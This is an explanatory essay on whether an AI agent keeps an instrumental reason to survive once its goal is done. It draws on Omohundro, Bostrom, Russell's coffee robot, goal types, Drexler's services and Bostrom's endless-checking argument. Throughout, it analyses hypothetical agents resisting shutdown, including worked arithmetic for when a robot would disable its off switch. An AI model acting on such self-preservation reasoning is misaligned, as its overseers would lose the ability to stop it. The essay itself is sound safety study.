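# Does an AI agent still have a reason to survive once its goal is achieved?

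## Why would an agent need to survive, and why might that need end?

Self-preservation in an artificial agent is behaviour that keeps the agent running, such as avoiding damage or preventing people from switching it off. AI safety researchers have discussed it since at least 2008, mainly because people who build powerful systems want to be able to stop them. Their usual explanation is that an agent generally can't achieve its goal while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on as long as the work lasts, even if it has no wish to live. Most accounts contain little about what happens to that reason once the work is over.

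The standard illustration is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. It comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. On a conference slide, Russell (2017) answered people who think engineers can avoid the problem by not giving machines "human" goals like self-preservation. He replied that death isn't bad in itself: "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". A year earlier, he wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a machine would wish to preserve its own existence simply because it has a purpose, and that this wish is neither innate nor something humans put in.

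### Final goals and instrumental reasons

A final goal (often called a "terminal goal") is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it helps to achieve a final goal. The coffee robot's only final goal is for the coffee to reach the person who asked for it. The robot has instrumental reasons to find the kitchen, keep the cup level and stay switched on, which matter to it only because they help the coffee get there.

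Saying that a system "wants" something here means that it picks actions according to what it expects them to bring about. It doesn't imply that the system has feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) objects to calling instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests a psychological tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He notes that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

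Instrumental reasons depend entirely on the goals behind them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, illustrates this with an umbrella. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to open it. That reason goes away if the umbrella is full of holes, because opening it no longer helps. Someone who would rather get wet never had the reason at all. Likewise, the robot has an instrumental reason to stay switched on only if doing so helps it achieve a goal.

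It is hard to define what it means for an action to help a goal. A natural proposal is that the action makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would, but Sharadin gives the counterexample of a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing. Doing nothing helps him, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin prefers to compare one action with another, so that doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. He uses this against Bostrom, arguing that loose claims about what promotes almost any goal are incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. This criticism is weaker for shutdown than for hoarding resources, his main target, because the alternative to the robot staying on is already clear: it goes off.

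### The argument for self-preservation

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the argument an influential early form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. He listed self-protection among several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained that a chess robot that is off or destroyed plays no more chess, so any action that allows this has very low utility by the robot's own values, and the robot will act strongly to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to a single conditional and complained that very smart adults kept disputing it. He also conceded that the logic fails for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself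 off, but he thought these were irrelevant to most real systems.

Bostrom's version applies to an agent with a final goal "that extends some way into the future". In many scenarios, such an agent will be able to make its goal more likely to come about if it is still around later, so it has an instrumental reason now to try to survive. Bostrom treats this as one case of his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

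Two details in this short passage matter a great deal for an agent that has finished its work.

The first is the condition that the agent's final goal concerns something in the future that the agent could still affect. While the robot is in the corridor, its goal concerns the next few minutes. Once the coffee is on the desk, it's no longer obvious that the goal concerns the future at all. Bostrom's reasoning doesn't imply that every agent with a goal always has a reason to survive, although people often repeat it as if it did.

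The second is that survival need not be among the agent's final goals at all. Humans usually do place final value on their own survival, Bostrom says, but designers could build an artificial agent that places none on it. This follows from his broader view that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. His examples are an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, one that calculates decimals of pi indefinitely, and one that maximises the number of paperclips. For agents like these, the instrumental reason is the only reason to survive, and if it goes there is nothing underneath it. (It's also notable that counting the sand on one island looks like a job with an end, while the decimals of pi never run out. Which goals can be finished is a question of its own.)

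Omohundro's example obscures the issue because a robot whose goal is to play good chess always has another game to play. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes a computer player whose only purpose is to win the game, and says it would have reason not to want to be turned off "during the game". That qualifier is right, but it leaves open whether the player would still have a reason once the game is over.

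### Putting a number on the reason

The standard model of a goal-directed agent, the expected utility maximiser, helps us say exactly when an agent has a reason to survive. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes that action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

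Omohundro argued in his talk that sufficiently advanced systems would tend towards this model, because an agent that departs from it is open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending resources without ending up better off by its own standards. Bostrom gives such arguments less weight, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it has little to gain from removing every inconsistency in its preferences. That seems right, since the model is an idealisation that makes the reasoning exact but may fit a real system badly.

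Within the model, write V(on) for the expected utility, by the agent's own goals, of remaining in operation, and V(off) for the expected utility of being shut down now. The value of staying on is the difference:

value of staying on = V(on) − V(off)

An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if it expects its goal to be better served if it survives than if it doesn't. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes this comparison for a paperclip-making system, which has a strong incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts fewer paperclips in a universe where it has been destroyed than in one where it still works. In the paper's formal model, every sequence of actions ends with a command to halt, and the utility of a whole history is the utility of its final state, so running has value only through its effect on that state.

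Invented numbers for the coffee robot can illustrate the difference. If its utility is 1 when the coffee arrives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected utility is the probability that the coffee arrives.

| Situation | V(on) | V(off) | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor, no one else likely to bring coffee | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| In the corridor, an identical robot ready to take over | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
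| Faulty cup holder, and a better robot comes only if this one is off | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Coffee delivered, with certainty and for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot in the second row hasn't achieved its goal, but it has almost no reason to survive because the coffee will arrive either way. Bostrom similarly observes that software agents, which can copy themselves or move between machines, may have little reason to preserve one particular copy. It is often more important to them that something with the same final goal carries on. The robot in the third row has a reason to be shut down. So an agent can lack or lose a reason to survive even while its goal is unfinished.

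A positive value also doesn't determine whether the robot will disable its off switch. In later lecture slides, Russell gives the robot's reasoning in steps: I must fetch the coffee, I can't fetch it if I'm dead, therefore I must disable my off-switch. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. If the robot in the first row thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will press the switch, disabling it would save 0.009 in expected utility (1 per cent of 0.90). If tampering with the switch carries a 2 per cent risk of spilling the coffee, the robot does better to leave it alone. The robot still has a reason to stay on, but not one strong enough to justify disabling the switch. If the chance of someone pressing the switch were 50 per cent, disabling it would be much the better choice.

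### The completion argument

The last row of the table is where the instrumental reason runs out. The reasoning behind it can go by the name of the completion argument:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its survival serves one of its final goals.
2. Once an agent has achieved a goal, nothing can serve that goal any further.
3. The agent has no other unfinished final goal.
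4. The agent is certain that it has achieved the goal.
5. Nothing can undo the achievement.

So the agent's instrumental reason to survive ends.

The first premise is close to a definition, and almost everyone who writes about instrumental reasons accepts something like it. The second is also hard to deny if "achieved" means fully achieved, since nothing can make coffee that has already arrived arrive more fully.

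The other three usually go unstated. When someone says that the coffee robot would have no reason to resist shutdown after the delivery, they are picturing a robot with nothing else on its list, no doubt about whether the cup reached the right desk, and no concern that somebody will take the cup away again. Each of these assumptions does separate work in the arithmetic. Let p(on) be the probability, as the agent sees it, that the goal ends up achieved if the agent stays on, and p(off) the same if it shuts down. Let u be the utility it attaches to that goal, and let D be the difference that staying on makes to all its other final goals together. If the utilities of the goals simply add up, then:

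value of staying on = u × (p(on) − p(off)) + D

The second and third premises together set D to zero. The fourth sets the probability that the goal has been achieved to 1, and the fifth keeps it there whether the agent is on or off, so the bracket is also zero. Without the third, fourth or fifth premise, a positive value could remain, though possibly a tiny one. If staying on has no downside, even a tiny positive value is enough for an expected utility maximiser to prefer staying on.

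People who disagree about finished agents disagree about whether an agent can be certain it has finished, and how much a lack of certainty would matter. In an early exchange, Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* considers whether engineers could build a machine that switches itself off at a specified time or after completing a task. Tyler reports an objection that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. As Tyler tells it, a small doubt would be enough to keep the machine running, because switching off by mistake would be so bad. Tyler calls this sloppy, arguing that a well-built agent wouldn't act on doubts for which it had no good evidence, and that the designers decide how much utility the machine assigns to being off. Neither side questions that the machine's reason to stay on comes from its goal. Bostrom raises a similar worry about uncertainty in a footnote about an agent that wants only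 32 paperclips.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the robot's goal gives it no reason to stay on, which is what a value of zero means. A reason to stop would require a negative value, as with the faulty cup holder. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot and a human who can switch it off, finds that a robot suitably uncertain about its objective has an incentive to keep its off switch working. The paper adds in passing that the same robot has no incentive to switch itself off. The coffee robot has no uncertainty left after its delivery, but it too could be entirely indifferent to shutdown and keep running until someone switches it off. If its owners want it to power down by itself, they have to give it a reason to, for instance by penalizing it for the electricity it uses.

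## Which goals can be finished, and when has an agent finished them all?

The completion argument applies only to goals an agent can finish. "Bring me a coffee" looks like one, unlike "make as many paperclips as possible", but many ordinary instructions are harder to classify. Someone who asks a software assistant to book a meeting usually also wants the meeting to stay in everyone's diary, and sending the invitations doesn't ensure that.

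### Four kinds of goal

Agent programmers sort goals into kinds because a software agent needs a rule for when to stop pursuing each one. Some use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about an endless sequence of states of the world. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) gives the standard definitions of the logic's basic terms. "Eventually p" is true at a given moment if p is true then or later. "Always p" is true if p is true then and at every later moment. "p until q" is true if q is true then or later, and p is true at every moment from the given one until q is.

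These terms make it possible to define the main kinds of goal exactly:

- An achievement goal has the form "eventually p". A robot that has to deliver one cup of coffee meets its goal at the first moment when the cup is on the desk.
- A maintenance goal has the form "always p", for example that the cup on the desk is never empty.
- A deadline goal has the form "p at some moment no later than t". It is an achievement goal with a limit on how late "eventually" can be.
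- An open-ended goal doesn't fit into a single true-or-false statement. A temporal formula only divides possible futures into those that satisfy it and those that don't. "As many paperclips as possible" ranks them, and a future with one more paperclip always ranks higher. Writing this down takes a utility function.

By these definitions, an agent can meet an achievement goal at a particular moment, but it never definitely fails one unless p becomes impossible. An agent fails a maintenance goal if it lapses even once, and its success is never final because it could still lapse later. A deadline goal is over by time t whatever happens, while an open-ended goal is never over.

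Working programmers are more tolerant of lapses in maintenance goals. In *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015) describe a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 30 per cent or more. When the charge falls below that, the rover stops, recharges and resumes maintaining the level. They say that such a goal is never complete in the way an achievement goal can be, and that the agent drops it only when the goal is no longer relevant. For the rover, that happens when it has explored everything on its list.

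Whether "eventually there is coffee on the desk" is true can depend on the time from which it is judged. Suppose the coffee arrives at ten o'clock and someone has drunk it by half past. The statement is true when judged from nine, whatever happens later, but when judged from eleven it is true only if another cup arrives. A robot that was given this goal at nine and judges it from then has finished once the first cup arrives. A robot that judges it afresh at every moment always needs another cup, so its goal is in effect "always eventually coffee", which no finite number of cups can satisfy. Two engineers could therefore write the same formula and build robots with very different reasons to survive.

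Booking a meeting combines an achievement goal with a maintenance goal. Dastani and colleagues point out that programmers would typically treat it as only an achievement goal, which misses what the user wants, because diaries change. They write the goal as "eventually, the meeting is in the diary and the participants stay available until it takes place". An assistant that books a Friday meeting on Monday therefore isn't finished until the meeting takes place, because it has to keep the participants available until then.

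### What an agent does with a goal it has met

Work on planning agents from around 1990 treats dropping a goal as part of being committed to one. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) specifies how committed an agent is by stating when it can drop its goals. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* sums up the strictest case, in which a "fanatically committed" agent keeps its goals until it believes that it has achieved them or that it can't. With a looser commitment, the agent may also drop a goal when some other specified condition holds. For example, it may stop trying to get coffee for someone who no longer wants it.

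Even a fanatical agent of this kind can drop a goal. Dastani and colleagues attach a success condition and a failure condition to each goal, and the program deletes the goal as soon as the agent believes either condition is true. Failure therefore removes the goal as a reason to survive, just as success does. If a robot believes the only coffee machine in the building is beyond repair, the goal of delivering coffee gives it no more reason to survive than if it had already made the delivery.

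In these planning programs, belief is all or nothing. Once the robot believes that the coffee has arrived, it deletes the goal, and a 2 per cent chance that the cup is on the wrong desk has no influence on what it does. An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, never deletes anything from its utility function, so the coffee keeps affecting its choices until no available action would change the probability that it arrived. The fourth premise of the completion argument therefore requires certainty in a utility maximiser but only belief in a planning agent.

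In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer represents the end of a task with an absorbing state, from which every action leads back to the same state with a reward of zero. Once the system reaches that state, its total future reward is zero whatever happens next, so staying on has zero value by construction.

This only works if the rewards give the system a reason to get there. Suppose the system discounts later rewards, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 (the discount factor). A robot that gets 1 for delivering the coffee, and nothing before that, should deliver at once. If it also gets 0.2 for each step it spends carrying the cup, then carrying it forever is worth 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + ... = 2, which is more than it can get by delivering now, so it never delivers. The instruction to fetch one cup is the same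 in both cases, but only the first reward scheme gives the robot a reason to finish.

All of this concerns the mathematics of training, but a trained system may pursue something other than reward. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on how advanced AI might develop, Drexler (2019) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning shouldn't be confused with agents that seek reward. An absorbing state in the training set-up is therefore only weak evidence that the trained system has a goal it can finish.

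### The coffee robot under each kind of goal

The table shows how much the coffee robot values staying on under four different goals. Each cup is worth 1 to it. In the one-cup rows, the robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering the cup if it stays on, at any time of day, and no chance if it's off. The robot knows for certain when a cup has arrived, and nobody can undo the delivery.

| The robot's goal | Kind | Morning, no cup yet | After the first cup | After noon, no cup yet |
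|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one cup | Achievement | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deliver one cup by noon | Deadline | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the cup full | Maintenance | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Deliver a cup in every period, without end | Open-ended | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 10 in the last row assumes that the robot never misses a cup while it's on, and that each cup counts 0.9 times as much as the one a period earlier. The sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. It's the same at the start of every period because infinitely many periods always remain, so the robot has as much reason to survive after a thousand cups as before the first.

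The maintenance row has no figure because the value depends on how likely the cup is to run dry with the robot there and without it. The row applies only if the robot refills an empty cup and counts that as an improvement. If "always" were read strictly, a robot that let the cup run dry once would have failed for good and lost its reason to survive.

In the deadline row, staying on has the same value for a robot that missed the noon deadline as for one that met it. Failing leaves the robot nothing more to do toward its goal, because nothing it does in the afternoon can get coffee onto the desk that morning.

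The afternoon zero also depends on fewer assumptions than the other zeros in the table. The zero after a delivered cup assumes that the robot is certain it delivered the coffee and that nothing can undo the delivery. The afternoon zero needs neither assumption. The robot may not know whether the cup it left outside the office reached the desk in time, but staying on doesn't change the probability that it did. If the coffee was there at noon, nobody can change that afterwards. So the completion argument doesn't need its fourth and fifth premises when the goal has a deadline. The robot can still be unsure of the time. If it hasn't delivered the coffee and gives a 1 per cent chance to its clock being fast, the value of staying on is 0.009 (1 per cent of 0.9).

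### Limits on scale and limits on time

People often say that a safe goal should be "limited", which can mean a limit on how much the agent is to achieve or on when the achievement counts. These two kinds of limit have different effects on the agent's reason to survive.

The goal "Make one million paperclips" limits the scale. A machine that makes 100 a minute finishes in just under a week, and its reason to survive then ends if it is sure of its count. If it jams on the third day, it still has a reason to stay on next month and next year, as long as it might be repaired. "Make as many paperclips as possible by noon" limits the time but not the scale. If each paperclip counts as 1, staying on is worth 6,000 for the same machine at eleven o'clock, 100 at a minute to twelve and 0 at noon. The reason to survive ends at noon even if the machine has been jammed all morning. If a goal has both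 limits, the reason ends when the first one is reached.

A time limit helps someone who wants to be able to switch the machine off, because they know the latest moment at which it could have a reason to resist. But the limit doesn't weaken that reason before then. If the machine with the deadline were switched off at eleven o'clock, it would make 6,000 fewer paperclips.

The time limit has to apply to the goal as well as to the agent's working hours. An agent that must stop work at noon but cares about paperclips made at any time doesn't need to survive past noon, but it has good reason to spend the morning building a factory that will keep making them without it.

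Neither limit restricts the means an agent may use. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, remarking to him around 1990 that an agent could serve a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The agent's reason to survive would end with the game, but it could take those resources before then.

### Agents with more than one goal

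So far the robot has had one goal at a time. The third premise of the completion argument is that the agent has no other unfinished final goal, which is a strong assumption for a more complicated agent.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises the usual argument for self-preservation on related grounds. He separates the claim that something would help to achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Agents have several goals and won't always advance one at the expense of the rest. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

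Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to switching machines off. Even if survival helps an agent with one of its goals, it might not help with the whole set, which could include respect for what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. Suppose the coffee robot gives a weight of 1 to the coffee and 2 to doing as its owner asks. If its owner asks it to shut down while it's still in the corridor, the value of staying on is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it shuts down with the coffee task unfinished.

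Thorstad uses this gap between one goal and the whole set to argue that people are too quick to predict that AI systems will avoid shutdown. But the same gap also undermines the opposite prediction. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, that goal no longer gives it a reason to survive, but its other goals might. Anyone who concludes from the delivery alone that the robot is now indifferent to shutdown makes the same mistake that Thorstad criticises.

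For the completion argument, an agent has finished all its final goals when staying on would make no difference to any of them, even if it failed at some. An agent that has achieved one goal, missed the deadline for another and knows it cannot achieve a third has finished in this sense, because D, the difference that staying on makes to its other goals, is zero.

### One small preference that never runs out

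Even a slight preference can make D nonzero. Suppose the robot has developed a slight preference for recording the temperature in the corridor. It can take one reading per period for as long as it runs. Each reading is worth 1, and the goal has a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for the coffee. By the same sum as before, the readings are worth 10, or 0.01 once weighted.

Before the delivery, the value of staying on is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91. The readings account for about 1 per cent of that, so an observer would hardly notice their influence. After the delivery, only the readings contribute, and the value of staying on is 0.01. If the robot loses nothing by running, that is enough for it to prefer staying on as long as there are readings to take. If it counted the electricity for all those readings as a loss of 0.02, it would do better to switch off.

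Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) make this argument on a cosmic scale in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer is "Probably not." They compare a person's desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once there is enough air she stops thinking about it and doesn't stockpile canisters. There's no such point with making the world better. Add the two together and the person's preferences as a whole can't be satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complex preferences, and they think one that is never perfectly satisfied would be enough for it to want all the universe's remaining resources. (They say much the same about a goal that the AI can never be certain it has achieved,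 and about anything it wants to defend until the end of time.)

They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be difficult or impossible to satisfy fully. If each preference independently had, to use an invented figure, a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, an agent with one preference would have a 95 per cent chance of being able to finish. That chance would fall to about 36 per cent with 20 preferences and under 1 per cent with 100. Nobody knows the real figures, and preferences that come out of the same training process probably aren't independent, but it seems hard to be confident that a complicated agent has no open-ended preferences.

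The argument's arithmetic is correct, and it applies more easily to survival than to taking over the universe, because the agent may give up almost nothing by surviving. How much follows from it depends on what else the agent cares about.

Thorstad's bank robbery example works as a reply here, although he directs it at claims about power-seeking in general. His desire for money may never run out, but he still doesn't rob banks, because doing so would damage things he cares about more. Those other preferences still count when they are already satisfied. The diver's desire for air has no effect on her while she sits on the boat, but it would affect her choice if someone offered her money to stay under water. Likewise, a small open-ended preference only decides between options that are equally good by the agent's weightier preferences. Whether accepting and resisting shutdown are equally good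 in this way depends on whether any of those weightier preferences concern obeying a request to shut down.

Small weights can also have the opposite effect. The debate around *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a thought experiment in which weaker creatures wonder what arriving humans will do to them. One hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, will leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look, and to change it in ways the creatures would hate. So a tiny preference can be decisive when acting on it takes few resources, though it may not have the effect that others hoped for.

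Suppose the robot likewise has a slight preference, worth 0.02, for switching off when someone asks. In the corridor this makes no difference, because staying on is worth 0.91. After the delivery, staying on is worth only 0.01, so the robot switches off when asked. Finishing the main task can therefore make an agent much easier to switch off, even if it never becomes indifferent to shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful AI such a preference. That is a serious worry about engineering, but the arithmetic of open-ended goals neither supports it nor counts against it.

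Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy some of an AI's unintended preferences when these take little effort or resources to satisfy, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and satisfying them doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. It argues that refusing needlessly turns a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but does sloppy work because it also wants to score well. Giving it the good score might let it concentrate on the work.

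This could reduce the number of things an AI still wants, but not to zero if even one open-ended preference remained. The drive to score well may be such a preference. A good score on the current task would satisfy an AI that wants only that, but an AI that wants good scores in general will want another when the next task arrives.

### Does an assistant ever finish?

Most users give an AI assistant one task after another. Between tasks it has nothing to do, but whether it has finished depends on what its goal was.

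An assistant whose only final goal is its current task gets no reason to survive from the tasks that may follow. Even if it is quite sure that someone will want coffee at three o'clock, making that coffee isn't one of its goals until they ask, so it loses nothing by being off when the request comes. An assistant with a standing aim to be useful has a reason to be on at three, because making the coffee would serve a goal it already has.

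Suppose the assistant has a 50 per cent chance of getting a request in each coming period and succeeds with 90 per cent of requests. Each period is then worth 0.45 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, counting from the next period, the future is worth 0.45 × 9 = 4.05, more than four times the 0.9 that the one-cup robot had at stake before its delivery. So the idle assistant has a stronger reason to keep running than a robot in the middle of its only job.

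The two assistants would be very hard to tell apart while they were working. Both would find the kitchen and keep the cup level. They would behave differently once the coffee had arrived and someone went to switch them off.

As with the one-cup robot, a replacement can remove this reason to stay on. If the assistant wants people to get their coffee, whoever brings it, an equally good replacement reduces the value of staying on to zero, and a better one makes it negative. If the assistant wants to bring the coffee itself, the replacement's successes don't count, and the value of staying on remains 4.05. "Be useful" could mean either goal, and people who write instructions for an assistant, or train it on examples of helpful behaviour, may not notice which one they have asked for.

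Jobs with a clear end can also grow. Thangarajah and colleagues describe a Mars rover that estimates how close it is to being released from looking after its battery. Its list starts with two items, a rock and a canyon, so once it has explored the rock its estimate is 50 per cent. Then it finds four priority targets in the canyon. It has now done one item out of five, and the estimate falls to 20 per cent. The same could easily happen to an assistant on a long research project if each answer raises more questions that fall within its instructions.

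### Drexler's bounded services

Perhaps, then, people should avoid building agents with standing aims at all. Drexler's report makes the fullest case for this, proposing that even superintelligent AI could take the form of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time", unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit.

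Drexler starts from Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and infers that a very high level can go with a small, bounded task. He says the usual argument for self-preservation, though it covers a wide range of goals, applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and wouldn't acquire one by becoming more intelligent. Long-term subgoals such as self-preservation wouldn't help with a task like that and would waste resources, so developers who optimise a system for the task can train those subgoals away.

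This is slightly overstated. A bounded task gives an agent some reason to survive until the task is done, as the robot in the corridor shows, and if the task takes a month, the reason lasts a month. The bounds stop the reason from outlasting the task, and if the task takes two seconds, the reason has little time to matter.

Drexler thinks that running the whole operation can also be divided into tasks with their own limits, such as asking users what they need, choosing and setting up systems, supplying them with resources, checking the quality of the service and upgrading it. The service might go on for decades without any one system having a goal that lasts that long. He grants that something resembling self-preservation would still exist, because systems that provide a valuable service tend not to be scrapped. He calls this a tropism, a term also used for a plant's growth towards light.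 In his account, it comes from local incentives across the whole economy, without any agent planning to survive.

Scott Alexander raised the two main doubts about the proposal in his 2019 *Book Review* of the report on Slate Star Codex. First, he wondered whether people would stick to services. If an agent that can think up its own strategies is more effective than a service that passes suggestions to a human, there will be pressure to build the agent. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander admitted that he didn't understand why. Second, Alexander asked whether agents might be easier to train than services for some purposes, so that developers end up with an agent without having planned one.

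The other doubt is whether the report fits how AI has developed. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, which is broadly sympathetic, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once on a wide range of data and then use for many different tasks. The post interprets the report as describing a separate model for each job, trained from scratch to do only that, but allows that Drexler may not have intended this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler himself judged that his abstract model fits the present quite well, even though language models turned out very differently from anything he had expected.

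The doubt about foundation models matters more for the question of survival. When a system can only translate sentences, it's fairly safe to infer that it has no goal beyond translating them. When one model translates a sentence for one person and then spends hours repairing software for another, the user still sets the bounds of each task, but the model's own goals may extend beyond them. Its training rewarded it for being useful across all of these tasks, which could have produced an agent that cares only about the current task or one that cares about being useful in general. An agent that cares only about the current task would have no reason to stay on once the translation is done, but one that cares about being useful in general might still have a reason.

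## Would an agent that has finished keep checking its result?

The completion argument depends on the robot being certain that the coffee has arrived. A real robot would always have some doubt. It may have misread the name on the door or mistaken a pencil pot for a cup, and in either case staying on to check again could help. Bostrom has argued that doubts like these could keep an agent running long after it appears to have done its job.

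Residual doubt is the probability that an agent still assigns to having failed after it has finished its task. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that it has fetched the coffee, its residual doubt is 0.01.

### From 32 paperclips to a million

Bostrom first made the argument for continued checking in 2012, in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. He imagined an expected utility maximiser that has achieved its goal of making 32 paperclips. It could use extra resources to test whether all 32 exist and meet the specifications, and to correct any mistakes. It could then run a second batch of tests, and a third. Each batch is worth far less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom included the condition that the agent would do this "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of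 doing so".

Nick Bostrom gave the argument a bigger role in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a superintelligence too powerful for anyone to stop, whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After building a factory and making a million, it carries on instead of halting, because a sensible Bayesian agent (one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and updates them on new evidence) never gives exactly zero probability to having failed.

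If the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, an extra one would spoil the result, so the agent counts them instead of making more. It recounts and inspects them over and over, and builds ever more computing hardware to think about obscure ways it could have gone wrong, such as hallucinating the whole production run. Bostrom says that loosening the target to anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 doesn't help, because the agent can't be completely sure it has hit that range either.

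"At least" and "exactly" goals lead to different behaviour. A robot whose goal is at least one cup of coffee on the desk doesn't need to check that the cup is there. It can keep bringing more cups in case the earlier ones went missing. A robot whose goal is exactly one cup has to check before bringing another.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the agent loses nothing by checking. In the book, Bostrom states as fact that the agent loses nothing by continuing, though he exempts agents with a special kind of motivation and goals that penalise very wide effects on the world. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, using an example with ten paperclips. She leaves out the condition and claims that trying to become more certain is always more valuable to the agent than stopping, which is true only if the agent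 loses nothing by checking.

### Why the last of the doubt never goes away

Bostrom's claim about probability is correct for an ideal Bayesian agent. Suppose a robot has a residual doubt of 0.01, which is odds of 1 to 99 that it has failed, and goes back to check. The check always confirms the coffee is there when it is, and wrongly confirms it one time in ten when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each confirmation multiplies the odds of failure by 0.1, so the first lowers them to 1 to 990 and the second to 1 to 9,900.

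The odds that the delivery failed never reach zero, however many times the robot multiplies them by 0.1. A check would multiply them by zero only if it could never show a failed delivery as successful, and the robot would have to be certain of that. Its only grounds for certainty would be more evidence of the same fallible kind.

An ideal Bayesian has no doubts about arithmetic, but a real computer asked for ten decimal places of pi has some reason to double-check, because hardware sometimes fails. Rounding, however, can eliminate a computer's remaining doubt. A machine that stores its probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit number can't distinguish 0.99999999999999999 from 1, so with the checks just described, its stored probability would reach exactly 1 after about fifteen confirmations. If it stored the probability of failure instead, it could go on for about 300 more. A programmer's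 choice of which number to store could therefore decide whether the machine ever stops, which suggests not reading too much into an ideal agent's doubt never quite disappearing.

### What another look is worth

Whether the agent acts on its doubt depends on how much another check could help. Suppose the delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, each check catches a failed delivery with probability 0.9, and the robot can always fix a failure it catches. A check is then worth 0.9 times the probability that the delivery has failed. Suppose also that the robot loses 0.0005 for each check, perhaps because its designers penalise it for using electricity.

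| Check | Residual doubt beforehand | Value of the check | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| Second | about 0.001 | about 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Third | about 0.0001 | about 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

The robot checks twice and stops. It still assigns a probability of about 1 in 10,000 to the coffee never having arrived, but another check isn't worth the electricity. If checking used no electricity, every value in the last column would be positive, however far the table continued, and the robot would never stop.

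The robot soon stops checking even if the penalty for each check is very small. If the penalty were a thousandth as large, 0.0000005, the robot would make five checks instead of two. Multiplying the importance of the coffee by a thousand would have the same effect. Each check is worth a tenth as much as the one before, so a factor of a thousand justifies only three more checks. Bostrom's conclusion holds only for an agent that has no penalty at all for checking.

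The model assumes that the checks are independent, which favours endless checking. In practice, the same mistake often affects all of them. If part of the robot's doubt is that its camera may show a cup whether or not there is one, looking again with that camera won't reduce that doubt. The robot needs another kind of check, such as asking the person at the desk. Asking would also uncover errors that no camera could, such as bringing tea when the person wanted coffee.

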